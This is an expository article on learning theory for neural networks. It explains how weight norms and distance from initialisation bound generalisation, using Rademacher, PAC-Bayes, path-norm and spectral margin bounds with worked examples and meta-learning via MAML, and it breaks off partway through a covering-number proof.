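# Weight norms and distance from initialisation as controls on generalisation, in deep networks and in meta-learning

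## Generalisation, matrix norms and learning across tasks

Generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data not used in its training. A neural network is a model built from layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. One such function is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from initial weights, usually random, and changes them in small steps to lower the error on a set of examples. Many networks have far more weights than examples. These networks often predict well on new data, although classical statistics suggests that they would memorise their examples and predict badly on anything else.

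One family of explanations for generalisation is based on the size of the weights instead of their number. If training ends with weights that are small or close to their initial values, the network belongs to a much smaller set of functions than its architecture can express. Theorems limit how far the error on new data can exceed the training error for every function in that set. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, where the initial weights come from earlier training on other data, and to a form of meta-learning in which an algorithm chooses the initial weights so that many later tasks each need only a small change.

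The training sample consists of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error L̂(f) of a predictor f is its average loss on the sample, and the expected error L(f) is its average loss over the whole distribution. The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Because the distribution is unknown, experimenters can't compute L(f) and instead estimate it on a separate test set. A predictor can have a small gap and still be poor, as with a classifier that guesses at random, whose gap is near zero.

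### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the problem its standard form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights (about 33 per training image), fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

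The two runs share an architecture, a number of weights and an optimiser, but their generalisation gaps are about 14 and 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on what the runs share must allow a 90-point gap for both, so it cannot explain why one gap is only 14 points. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels even on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions.

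Explicit penalties on the weights do not account for the difference either. Weight decay, which penalises the squared Euclidean norm of the weights, raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%. With weight decay, Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly, though AlexNet, an older design, did not. Ordinary training may still keep the weights small, or close to their initial values, without an explicit penalty, and norm bounds depend on that possibility.

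In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the answers that researchers have since proposed to this puzzle and argue that an explanatory gap remains. They also recall that Neyshabur and colleagues observed in 2015 that test error kept falling as networks grew past the size at which they could fit MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 perfectly, whereas counting parameters would lead us to expect it to rise.

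### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

If a predictor f is fixed before the data are drawn, the gap is easy to control, because L̂(f) is an average of n independent numbers and typically falls within about 1/√n of its mean. This argument fails for a trained predictor, because training chooses f using the same sample from which L̂(f) is computed.

The classical solution is uniform convergence. A class of functions F has this property when, with high probability over the sample, training and expected error are close for all members of F at once, so it doesn't matter which member training picks. The random-label runs count against the simplest version of this idea, in which F contains every function that training can reach. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if uniform convergence held on this F, a network with 90% expected error would have a training error near 90%, but the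 training error was zero.

Rademacher complexity puts a number on how freely a class can fit noise. Draw n independent signs εᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class that matches them best on the sample:

Rad(F) = E_ε [ sup_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

The main theorem, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove in textbook form, runs as follows. Write ℓ∘F for the class of losses that the predictors in F incur, with values in [0, 1]. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

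L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2 Rad(ℓ∘F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The proof starts from the fact that changing one example shifts the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's concentration inequality then implies that, with high probability, the largest gap is close to its average. To bound that average, we then replace L(f) by the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the real and imaginary samples leaves all probabilities unchanged, so we can insert random signs without changing the expected value. Splitting the supremum between the two samples produces the factor 2. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) formalised this line of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their version states some conditions that textbooks tend to pass over,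 such as when the supremum over an uncountable class is a valid random variable.

The definition of Rademacher complexity nearly describes the random-label experiment. If a class of ±1-valued classifiers can match any signs on the sample, its Rademacher complexity is 1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the theorem is then vacuous, because its upper bound on the error rate is above 1.

Many proofs reach Rademacher complexity through covering numbers. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within distance u of one of them, where distance means the root-mean-square difference on the sample. If no function in F has root-mean-square size above c, then Dudley's entropy integral, which Sonoda and colleagues also formalised, gives for any α between 0 and c/2

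Rad(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from α to c/2.

Complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the cover. Doubling that number therefore adds very little, and very large classes can still have modest complexity.

### The bound for linear predictors

A linear predictor gives input x the score ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of x with a weight vector w. Take all weight vectors within Euclidean distance B of some centre w₀, chosen without reference to the sample, and suppose every input has Euclidean norm at most R. Write w = w₀ + v with ‖v‖ ≤ B. The Rademacher complexity splits:

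Rad(F) = E_ε [ (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ ⟨w₀, xᵢ⟩ ] + E_ε [ sup_{‖v‖ ≤ B} (1/n) ⟨v, Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ⟩ ].

The term in w₀ has no supremum in it, and each εᵢ averages to zero, so the whole term vanishes. In what remains, the best v has length B and points along Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ. Hence

Rad(F) = (B/n) E_ε ‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖ ≤ (B/n) √( E_ε ‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖² ),

by Jensen's inequality. Expanding the square gives a double sum of terms E[εᵢεⱼ] ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. For i ≠ j the signs are independent and the term is zero. For i = j it is ‖xᵢ‖². The sum is therefore at most nR², and

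Rad(F) ≤ (B/n) √(nR²) = BR/√n.

The bound depends on the radius of the ball but not on its centre w₀ or the dimension of w, so it is no looser for a million weights than for ten. Bandeira and colleagues derive it for a ball around zero. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, point out that the choice of centre does not matter for predictors with a single output, but prove that this does not hold for matrices of weights.

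The cancellation holds only under the definition without absolute values. Sonoda and colleagues mainly use a version with an absolute value inside the supremum, under which even a class that contains only w₀ has positive complexity. The result also depends on the choice of norm. If B limits the sum of the absolute weights and R the largest input coordinate, the dimension d reappears through a factor of √(2 ln(2d)). *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves upper and lower bounds for a family of such norms, so the dependence of complexity on the norm is not just an artefact of one proof.

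To get from scores to classification errors one needs the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. With labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x), the usual convention is y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Fix a margin γ > 0 and replace the count of mistakes by a ramp: loss 1 for margins below zero, falling in a straight line to 0 at margin γ. The ramp is Lipschitz with constant 1/γ, meaning that its output never changes by more than 1/γ times the change in its input. A result known as Talagrand's contraction lemma states that a ρ-Lipschitz loss multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most ρ. Together these give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the ball,

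error rate ≤ average ramp loss on the sample + 2BR/(γ√n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With R = γ = 1, n = 10,000 and B = 10, the middle term is 0.2, whether w₀ is the origin or a point 1,000 units away. In the second case, a ball around the origin would need a radius of about 1,000 to contain the same weights, which would raise the term to about 20.

The theorem requires a class fixed before the data are seen, but nobody knows in advance how far training will move the weights. The standard solution is to apply the theorem to balls of radius B = 1, 2, …, k, each with failure probability δ/k, and use the bound for the smallest ball that contains the trained weights. This adds an extra ln k under the last square root.

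This repair also bears on the main complaint of Sterkenburg and colleagues. They argue that classical theorems tie generalisation to the capacity of a class, whereas recent accounts of deep learning appeal to properties of one trained model, such as a low norm, without a theorem to justify doing so. The complaint has less force against norm bounds, because a ball of weights is a class and the theorem covers it. However, no repair can guarantee a numerically useful bound. If label noise makes even the best possible classifier err with probability q, then a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, and any valid bound on that gap must also be at least q, however large n is.

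A smaller norm does not always go with a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with the minimum-norm solution of a linear system. When they first applied a wavelet transform to the images, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. This contradicts no theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the error falls, but ranking the two predictors by norm would put them in the wrong order.

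### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds weight the members of a class by probability, whereas uniform convergence treats them all alike. A probability distribution P over the network's weights, called the prior, is chosen before seeing the data. A second distribution Q, usually clustered around the trained weights, is chosen after training, and each prediction uses weights drawn afresh from Q. The bounds penalise the move from P to Q through the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of ln(Q(w)/P(w)). It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q puts more probability where P put little.

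David McAllester proved the original theorem in the late 1990s. With a constant that Andreas Maurer supplied in 2004, a standard form is this: for a loss between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

E_Q L(w) ≤ E_Q L̂(w) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Q may depend on the data in any way, but P may not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off in which learning can adapt to the sample, but more adaptation increases the divergence penalty.

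Distance from the starting weights enters once both distributions are Gaussian. Let P have mean w₀, let Q have mean w, and give every coordinate in both the same variance σ². The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = E_{u∼Q} [ ‖u − w₀‖² − ‖u − w‖² ] / (2σ²).

Put u = w + σξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The bracket becomes ‖w − w₀‖² + 2σ⟨ξ, w − w₀⟩, and the inner product averages to zero. So

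KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The number of weights again does not appear explicitly, but it can still affect the bound through σ, because the network has to keep a low training error when noise of size σ is added to every weight. For n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 10 from initialisation, σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 5,000 and a square-root term of about 0.22. If the network tolerates only σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the term is about 2.2, which makes the bound vacuous even though the distance is the same.

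### Two ways to measure a matrix

Each layer of a network has a weight matrix W, and its size can be measured by different norms. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix read as one long vector. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The singular values of W are its stretch factors along its principal directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm but can be far smaller.

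A 1024 by 1024 weight matrix W₀ might be initialised with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and standard deviation 1/32, a common scale at that width. It has 1024² entries with an average square of 1/1024, so its squared Frobenius norm is about 1024 and its Frobenius norm is about 32. Its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, is only about 2. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) surveys the relevant theorem, which says that the largest singular value of an N by m matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries averages at most √N + √m and is close to that value for large matrices. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix that value is 64, and scaling the entries by 1/32 reduces it to 2. By the paper's tail bound, the chance that the spectral norm of W₀ exceeds 2.1 is at most slightly over 1%.

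Now add a rank-one update abᵀ, where a and b are vectors of length 1 in directions unrelated to W₀. This matrix sends b to a and everything perpendicular to b to zero, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 1. The Frobenius norm of the sum is about √1025, or 32.02. The spectral norm stays near 2. Along b itself the stretch does grow, from about 1 to about √2, but that is still below the maximum. (An update that lined up with the top singular directions of W₀ would be different, and would raise the spectral norm to about 3.)

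Training barely changes the norm of the weight matrix. The distance from initialisation, ‖W − W₀‖, measures the change directly. Here it is 1 in both the Frobenius and spectral norms, while the initial matrix has a Frobenius norm of 32. The two norms can also give very different distances. If the update were a random Gaussian matrix with Frobenius norm 1, its spectral norm would be only about 1/16.

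Real training appears to be closer to the rank-one case. The stable rank of a matrix, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂², is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to its Frobenius norm. It is about 256 for W₀ and exactly 1 for abᵀ. According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), weight matrices have high stable rank, but the stable rank of their training updates stays of order 1 as width grows.

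### Learning across tasks

If generalisation depends on how far the weights must move during training, a better starting point should help. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) make this argument in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* for networks that start from weights pre-trained on a large dataset. Meta-learning goes further by learning the starting point.

The set-up has two levels. There is a distribution over tasks, and each task is a learning problem of its own, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. An algorithm receives T tasks from this distribution, with n examples of each. The inner loop learns one task: it takes starting weights w₀ and a sample S and returns adapted weights A(w₀, S). The outer loop works across the T tasks and adjusts w₀, the meta-initialisation, so that the inner loop does well. The quantity to minimise is the transfer risk,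 the expected error on a new task after learning it from n examples, averaged over tasks:

transfer risk(w₀) = E_task E_S [ L_task(A(w₀, S)) ].

Meta-learning can overfit in two ways. The inner loop can fit the n examples of a task too closely, and the outer loop can learn a w₀ that suits only the T training tasks.

The best-known example is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. In its simplest form the inner loop is a single gradient step of size η on the training error of task t:

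w_t = w₀ − η ∇L̂_t(w₀).

The outer loop then draws fresh examples from the same tasks, measures the error L̂′_t of the adapted weights on them, and moves the starting point downhill with step size β:

w₀ ← w₀ − β ∇_{w₀} Σ_t L̂′_t(w_t).

MAML takes the outer gradient with respect to w₀ but evaluates the error at w_t, so by the chain rule each task contributes (I − η∇²L̂_t(w₀)) ∇L̂′_t(w_t), where I is the identity matrix. The second derivatives in this expression make MAML computationally intensive, and Finn and colleagues also tested an approximation that drops them. The method trains w₀ to perform well after one gradient step, and w₀ need not perform well before it.

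Nothing in MAML mentions a norm, yet the inner step controls distance all the same. It moves the weights by exactly η‖∇L̂_t(w₀)‖ in Euclidean norm. It is also the exact minimiser of

⟨∇L̂_t(w₀), w⟩ + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2η),

that is, of a straight-line approximation to the training error plus a penalty on squared distance from w₀. With the true training error in place of the approximation, this becomes biased regularisation, which penalises distance from a chosen vector instead of from zero. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, build their theory on this kinship between starting at a point and regularising towards it.

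The linear bound still holds when the outer loop chooses w₀ from other tasks, because w₀ is then independent of the new task's sample, as the derivation requires. The complexity of learning the new task is at most BR/√n, where B is the radius measured from w₀. In few-shot problems n is small, so B must also be small to keep the bound low. With n = 25 and R = 1, the bound is 0.2 for a radius of 1 and 2 for a radius of 10. Khodak and colleagues measure the similarity of tasks by how close together their optimal weights lie. When those optima are widely scattered, no starting point is near them all, so B can't be small for every task.

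## Bounds on the size of the weights

Bounds based on weight size are much older than the random-label experiments. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved one for sigmoid units, whose output is a Lipschitz function with a limited range. Suppose a network of such units has one hidden layer, and for each unit the absolute values of its weights sum to at most A. If the inputs have d coordinates, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most

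error estimate + A³ √(ln d / n),

leaving out factors logarithmic in A and n. The error estimate is the share of training examples that the network either misclassifies or gets right by only a small margin. The number of hidden units does not appear. Earlier theory had suggested that the number of examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

Two years before, in the conference paper *For valid generalization*, Bartlett had sketched the proof and argued that the magnitude of the weights matters more than their number. The key step is a lemma due to Maurey. It applies to a hidden layer of any size whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose outgoing weights have absolute values summing to A. One can choose k of the layer's units, with repeats allowed, and give each a weight of A/k or −A/k so that the new weighted sum differs from the original by at most A/√k in root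 mean square. When bounding covering numbers, one can therefore replace a layer of any size with one of k units, where k depends only on A and the accuracy required.

The bound gets worse quickly with depth. For L layers, A³ becomes (cA)^(L(L+1)/2), where c is a constant. With five layers the exponent is 15, so A = 2 gives a factor of about 33,000 even if c is 1.

### Peeling off the layers

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, replaced this with a product of one norm per layer, for ReLU networks. Their proof removes layers from the top, a method now called peeling. Write the network as

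f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x))),

with a single output, σ the ReLU, and Frobenius norms ‖W_j‖_F ≤ M_j. The Frobenius case shows how the method works.

First comes the top matrix. W_L enters only through an inner product, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Rad(F) ≤ M_L · E_ε sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ σ(W_{L−1} h(xᵢ))‖,

where h(x) is the input to layer L − 1. Next, let w_1, …, w_H be the rows of W_{L−1}. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c ≥ 0, so the length of each row can move outside the activation:

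‖Σᵢ εᵢ σ(W_{L−1} h(xᵢ))‖² = Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ( Σᵢ εᵢ σ(⟨w_k/‖w_k‖, h(xᵢ)⟩) )².

The squared lengths ‖w_k‖² sum to at most M_{L−1}². The right-hand side is largest when the best row has squared length M_{L−1}² and all other rows are zero, which removes the dependence on the width H.

That leaves M_{L−1} times the absolute value of a random sum over one unit's outputs. The contraction lemma now removes the activation. For a 1-Lipschitz function the lemma is free when there is no absolute value inside the supremum, but with an absolute value it costs a factor of 2. The supremum over the one remaining row turns the expression back into a norm:

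Rad(F) ≤ 2 M_L M_{L−1} · E_ε sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ)‖.

Since h(x) is itself σ(W_{L−2} …), the same two steps apply one layer down. After L − 1 rounds only the inputs are left, and E‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖ is at most R√n, exactly as for linear predictors. The result is

Rad(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L · R/√n.

Whether H drops out of the bound depends on the choice of norm. If we limit only the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights, the bound gains a factor of √H per layer. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that some such factor is unavoidable, because networks under this constraint can fit any labels on any number of points if they have three or more layers and enough width.

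The factor 2 is harder to judge. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that it disappears when the activation satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z) and the sum of absolute weights into each unit is bounded. The ReLU lacks this symmetry, and they gave an example with three data points in which adding a ReLU layer of norm 1 multiplies the complexity by 13/12. A layer-by-layer induction therefore needs a factor above 1 per layer, but this doesn't show that the true complexity of deep networks grows exponentially with depth.

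### From 2^L to √L

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the peeling argument but applied it to a different quantity. Let S be the supremum of Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) over the class, so that n·Rad(F) = E S. By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

E S ≤ (1/λ) ln E exp(λS).

They then peel inside the exponential. The absolute value still costs a factor of 2 per layer, because exp(|z|) ≤ exp(z) + exp(−z). But the 2 now multiplies the exponential instead of its exponent, and the logarithm turns 2^L into L ln 2. With M = M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L,

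n·Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) [ L ln 2 + ln E exp(λM ‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖) ].

The length ‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖ has mean at most R√n, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2R, so it stays close to its mean. A standard concentration argument bounds the right-hand side by

MR√n + (L ln 2)/λ + λM²R²n/2.

The best λ is √(2L ln 2)/(MR√n), which gives

Rad(F) ≤ MR (√(2L ln 2) + 1)/√n.

For ten layers with every M_j = 1 and R = 1, the factor in front of 1/√n falls from 512 in the older bound to about 4.7 in the newer one. Reducing the complexity to 0.1 takes about 26 million examples under the older bound and about 2,200 under the newer one.

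Golowich and colleagues derive a bound that does not depend explicitly on depth. They first consider a very thin network, a single ReLU unit followed by a chain of layers with one weight each. It computes the same functions as one unit, so adding layers to the chain can't make learning harder if the product of norms stays fixed. In wide networks, if the product M of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product Γ of the spectral norms, some layer among the first r must have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, which makes it close to a rank-one matrix. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so the network is nearly a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions add little complexity. The resulting bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), with an extra factor of √(ln(M/Γ)) and powers of ln n.

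Later work has refined the √L factor. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaces L under the root with a sum of one term per layer, each at most 1, so the new factor can be much smaller than √L. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a bound of the same type that grows as √(L + ln d), whereas a bound based on network size would grow with width. Exponential dependence on depth still appears in new settings. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reviews a recent peeling bound, for layers of limited norm and rank, in which this dependence is explicit. The researchers who proved that bound conjecture that the dependence can be removed.

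The product of norms is the larger problem. Golowich and colleagues point out that the product is 2^L even if each layer has a Frobenius norm of only 2, which undoes the whole gain. Real layers can have far larger norms. The 1024 by 1024 random matrix in the earlier example has Frobenius norm 32, and ten such layers give 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A large margin cannot compensate, because for inputs of norm 1 no score can exceed the product of the spectral norms, which here is about 2¹⁰. The ratio of norm product to margin is therefore at least about 10¹², and the bound would fall below 1 only with more than 10²⁴ examples.

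Nor is there much hope of removing the product while using only the norm of each layer. For some data and some loss, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order MR/√n, divided by the margin. (For networks of more than one layer their construction uses an activation that acts on the whole vector at once, so it does not quite settle the matter for ReLU networks.)

### Rescaling and the path norm

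A separate difficulty is that many different weights give the same function. If we double every weight in one layer of a ReLU network and halve every weight in the next, the output is unchanged for every input, because ReLU is homogeneous. The same holds for a single hidden unit if we multiply its incoming weights by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c.

The sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, is a poor measure of what a network computes because rescaling the layers can change the sum without changing the function. For example, two layers of Frobenius norm 1 have a sum of squares of 2. Multiplying the first by 100 and dividing the second by 100 raises the sum to just over 10,000 for the same function. The sum is also a poor measure of output scale in deep networks, since doubling every weight in a network of L layers multiplies the sum by 4 but the output by 2^L.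 The product of the layers' Frobenius norms is better because it doesn't change when whole layers are rescaled as in the example, but it still changes when the weights into a single unit are multiplied by a constant and the weights out of it are divided by the same constant.

For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_k v_k σ(⟨w_k, x⟩), the path norm fixes this. It is

Σ_k |v_k| ‖w_k‖,

with the Euclidean norm for w_k. In each term the factors c and 1/c cancel.

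A network of two units with w_1 = (3, 4), v_1 = 1, w_2 = (0, 1) and v_2 = −2 computes f(x) = σ(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2σ(x₂). Its path norm is 1 · 5 + 2 · 1 = 7. Three sets of weights for this function compare as follows.

| Weights | Sum of squares | Product of Frobenius norms | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 31 | 11.4 | 7 |
| First unit: w_1 doubled, v_1 halved | 105.25 | 20.7 | 7 |
| Both units rescaled so that ‖w_k‖ = \|v_k\| | 14 | 7 | 7 |

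The last row illustrates a theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues. The smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach is twice the path norm, because a² + b² ≥ 2ab, with equality when a = b. So for one hidden layer, weight decay acts as a penalty on the path norm once training has balanced the units. The path norm is also at most the product of the Frobenius norms of the two weight matrices, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

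The path norm bounds complexity directly. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, whose own theorems measure the path norm from initialisation, recall the argument for the standard version. Moving each ‖w_k‖ outside the ReLU writes f as a combination of units with weight vectors of length 1, and the absolute coefficients sum to the path norm. A combination of this kind correlates with random signs no better than its best single unit, up to that sum. The contraction lemma supplies a factor of 2, and for path norms up to B,

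Rad(F) ≤ 2BR/√n.

This is the peeling bound for two layers with the path norm in place of the product M_1 M_2. It equals 14R/√n for the function in the table, whichever weights represent that function, whereas the peeling bound ranges from 14R/√n to about 41R/√n over the three rows.

For deeper networks, Neyshabur and colleagues multiply the absolute weights along each path from an input coordinate to the output, then add up the products. Rescaling also leaves this sum unchanged, but their bound for it again contains 2^(L−1). *Path-SGD* (2015) introduces an update rule for training with such a measure. The rule commutes with rescaling, so two sets of weights that differ only by rescaling continue to do so throughout training. Although the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, an efficient implementation adds only about as much computation as one extra example per batch.

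Neyshabur and colleagues also object to path-based penalties. Any function a layered ReLU network can compute has a representation with the smallest possible path norm in which every hidden unit feeds only one other unit. Penalising the path norm therefore does not encourage a network to reuse features, within one function or across several tasks, although shared features are one of the usual arguments for deep networks.

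### Activations other than the ReLU

The Frobenius peeling argument uses homogeneity only to move the row lengths outside the activation. The contraction step requires only that the activation σ be Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0. If we limit the sum of absolute weights in each row instead of the Frobenius norm, the row step also works without homogeneity, because the norm left after removing a layer is the largest coordinate, which already belongs to a single row. Golowich and colleagues use this to prove a bound of order √(L + ln d) for any Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0, where R limits the largest input coordinate.

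The path norm depends more heavily on homogeneity. Lei and Xie note that an earlier bound for general activations used Σ_k |v_k| (1 + ‖w_k‖₁), where ‖w_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w_k. With the common choice |v_k| = 1/√H, the term Σ_k |v_k| alone equals √H, so the bound grows with the width H.

Magen and Shamir study what a bound on the Frobenius norm guarantees for functions x ↦ f(Wx), where ‖W‖_F ≤ B, inputs have norm at most 1, and f is a fixed ρ-Lipschitz function of the whole vector Wx. When weights are measured from zero, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε does not depend on the width or the input dimension, but it is exponential in ρ²B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a predictor with a single output, a constant multiple of ρ²B²/ε² examples is enough.

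The upper bound comes from the singular values of W. Their squares sum to at most B², so at most B²/ε² of them can exceed ε, and dropping the rest changes Wx by at most ε. Since f can magnify this error by a factor of ρ, keeping the output error below ε takes about ρ²B²/ε² dimensions, however many rows and columns W has. The bound is exponential because covering all Lipschitz functions on an r-dimensional space takes a grid whose size is exponential in r. The argument holds for every ρ-Lipschitz f at once, and the matching lower bound shows that fixing f in advance does not help in the worst case. That worst case is contrived, because the proof uses a W with exponentially many rows and an f built to assign arbitrary outputs to chosen points.

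The upper bound extends to deep networks by treating everything above the first layer as f. The sample size then depends on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the product of the other layers' spectral norms, but not separately on depth or width. It is still exponential in the square of those norms.

Ordinary activations act on each coordinate separately, and for these Magen and Shamir prove something more usable. With 1-Lipschitz activations and weights measured from zero, the complexity is at most of order

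L · R · (product of Frobenius norms) · (product of spectral norms of the first L − 2 layers) · (ln n)^(3(L−1)/2) / √n.

Width does not appear in the bound, and for fixed depth the required sample size is polynomial in the norms and in 1/ε. For one hidden layer, the bound exceeds the ReLU bound only by a constant factor and a power of ln n. In deep networks the gap is much larger. At n = 50,000 the logarithm contributes a factor of about 36 for each layer after the first, compared with a factor of 2 in the original peeling bound for ReLU networks.

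## Spectral norms and margins

The main weakness of the peeling bounds is their product of Frobenius norms, which becomes very large in deep networks. In 2017, two research groups proved bounds in which only the spectral norms multiply across layers, while the larger norms appear in a sum.

### The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, consider networks of the form

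f(x) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(… σ_1(W_1 x))),

where each activation σ_j is ρ_j-Lipschitz with σ_j(0) = 0. For each layer one fixes a reference matrix M_j before seeing the data. Write ‖A‖_{2,1} for the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of A. Each row holds the weights into one unit, so this (2,1)-norm adds up the lengths of the units' weight vectors. The spectral complexity of the network is

Λ = ( ∏_j ρ_j ‖W_j‖₂ ) · ( Σ_j ( ‖W_j − M_j‖_{2,1} / ‖W_j‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

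With probability at least 1 − δ, every margin γ > 0 and every choice of weights satisfy

error rate ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( RΛ ln H / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The Õ hides constants and further logarithms, and H here is the largest of the layer widths, the input dimension and the number of classes.

The product in Λ limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and multiplying it by R gives an upper limit on the scores.

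The second bracket corrects for the freedom that the weights still have once the Lipschitz constant is fixed. A layer contributes little to it if its weights stay close to the reference matrix, or if only a few of its units differ from that matrix. If all L layers have the same ratio r of (2,1)-norm to spectral norm, the bracket equals L^(3/2)·r. It therefore grows only polynomially with depth, and the exponential growth comes from the product.

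Any reference matrix that does not depend on the sample is valid. Bartlett and colleagues use zero for AlexNet and suggest the identity for residual networks, where each layer adds a change to its input. The initial weights are also valid, and using them makes the correction a distance from initialisation.

A larger margin γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as errors. Because the theorem holds for all γ at once, one may choose the best value after training.

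The constants are large. For norm limits fixed in advance, the complexity term in the paper's appendix is 72 ln(2H) ln(n) RΛ/(γ√n). With H = 1024 and n = 50,000, this is about 27 even if RΛ/γ is only 1. The theorem describes how complexity scales, but it gives no usable bound on the error rate at that sample size.

### Covering the network layer by layer

The proof bounds the covering number of the whole network and then applies Dudley's integral. It starts with a single layer. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n inputs, so that ‖X‖_F ≤ R√n. The layer's covering number is the smallest number of matrices such that every product WX with ‖W‖_{2,1} ≤ b lies within Frobenius distance ε of one of them.

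Row i of X holds the values of one input feature across the sample. Call it z_i. Row k of WX is then Σ_i W_ki z_i. So WX is a weighted sum of very simple matrices, each of which has one feature, scaled to length 1, in one row and zeros everywhere else. The weight on each simple matrix is W_ki‖z_i‖, and the absolute weights sum to at most

Σ_k Σ_i |W_ki| ‖z_i‖ ≤ Σ_k ‖w_k‖ ‖X‖_F ≤ b‖X‖_F,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to each row w_k of W.

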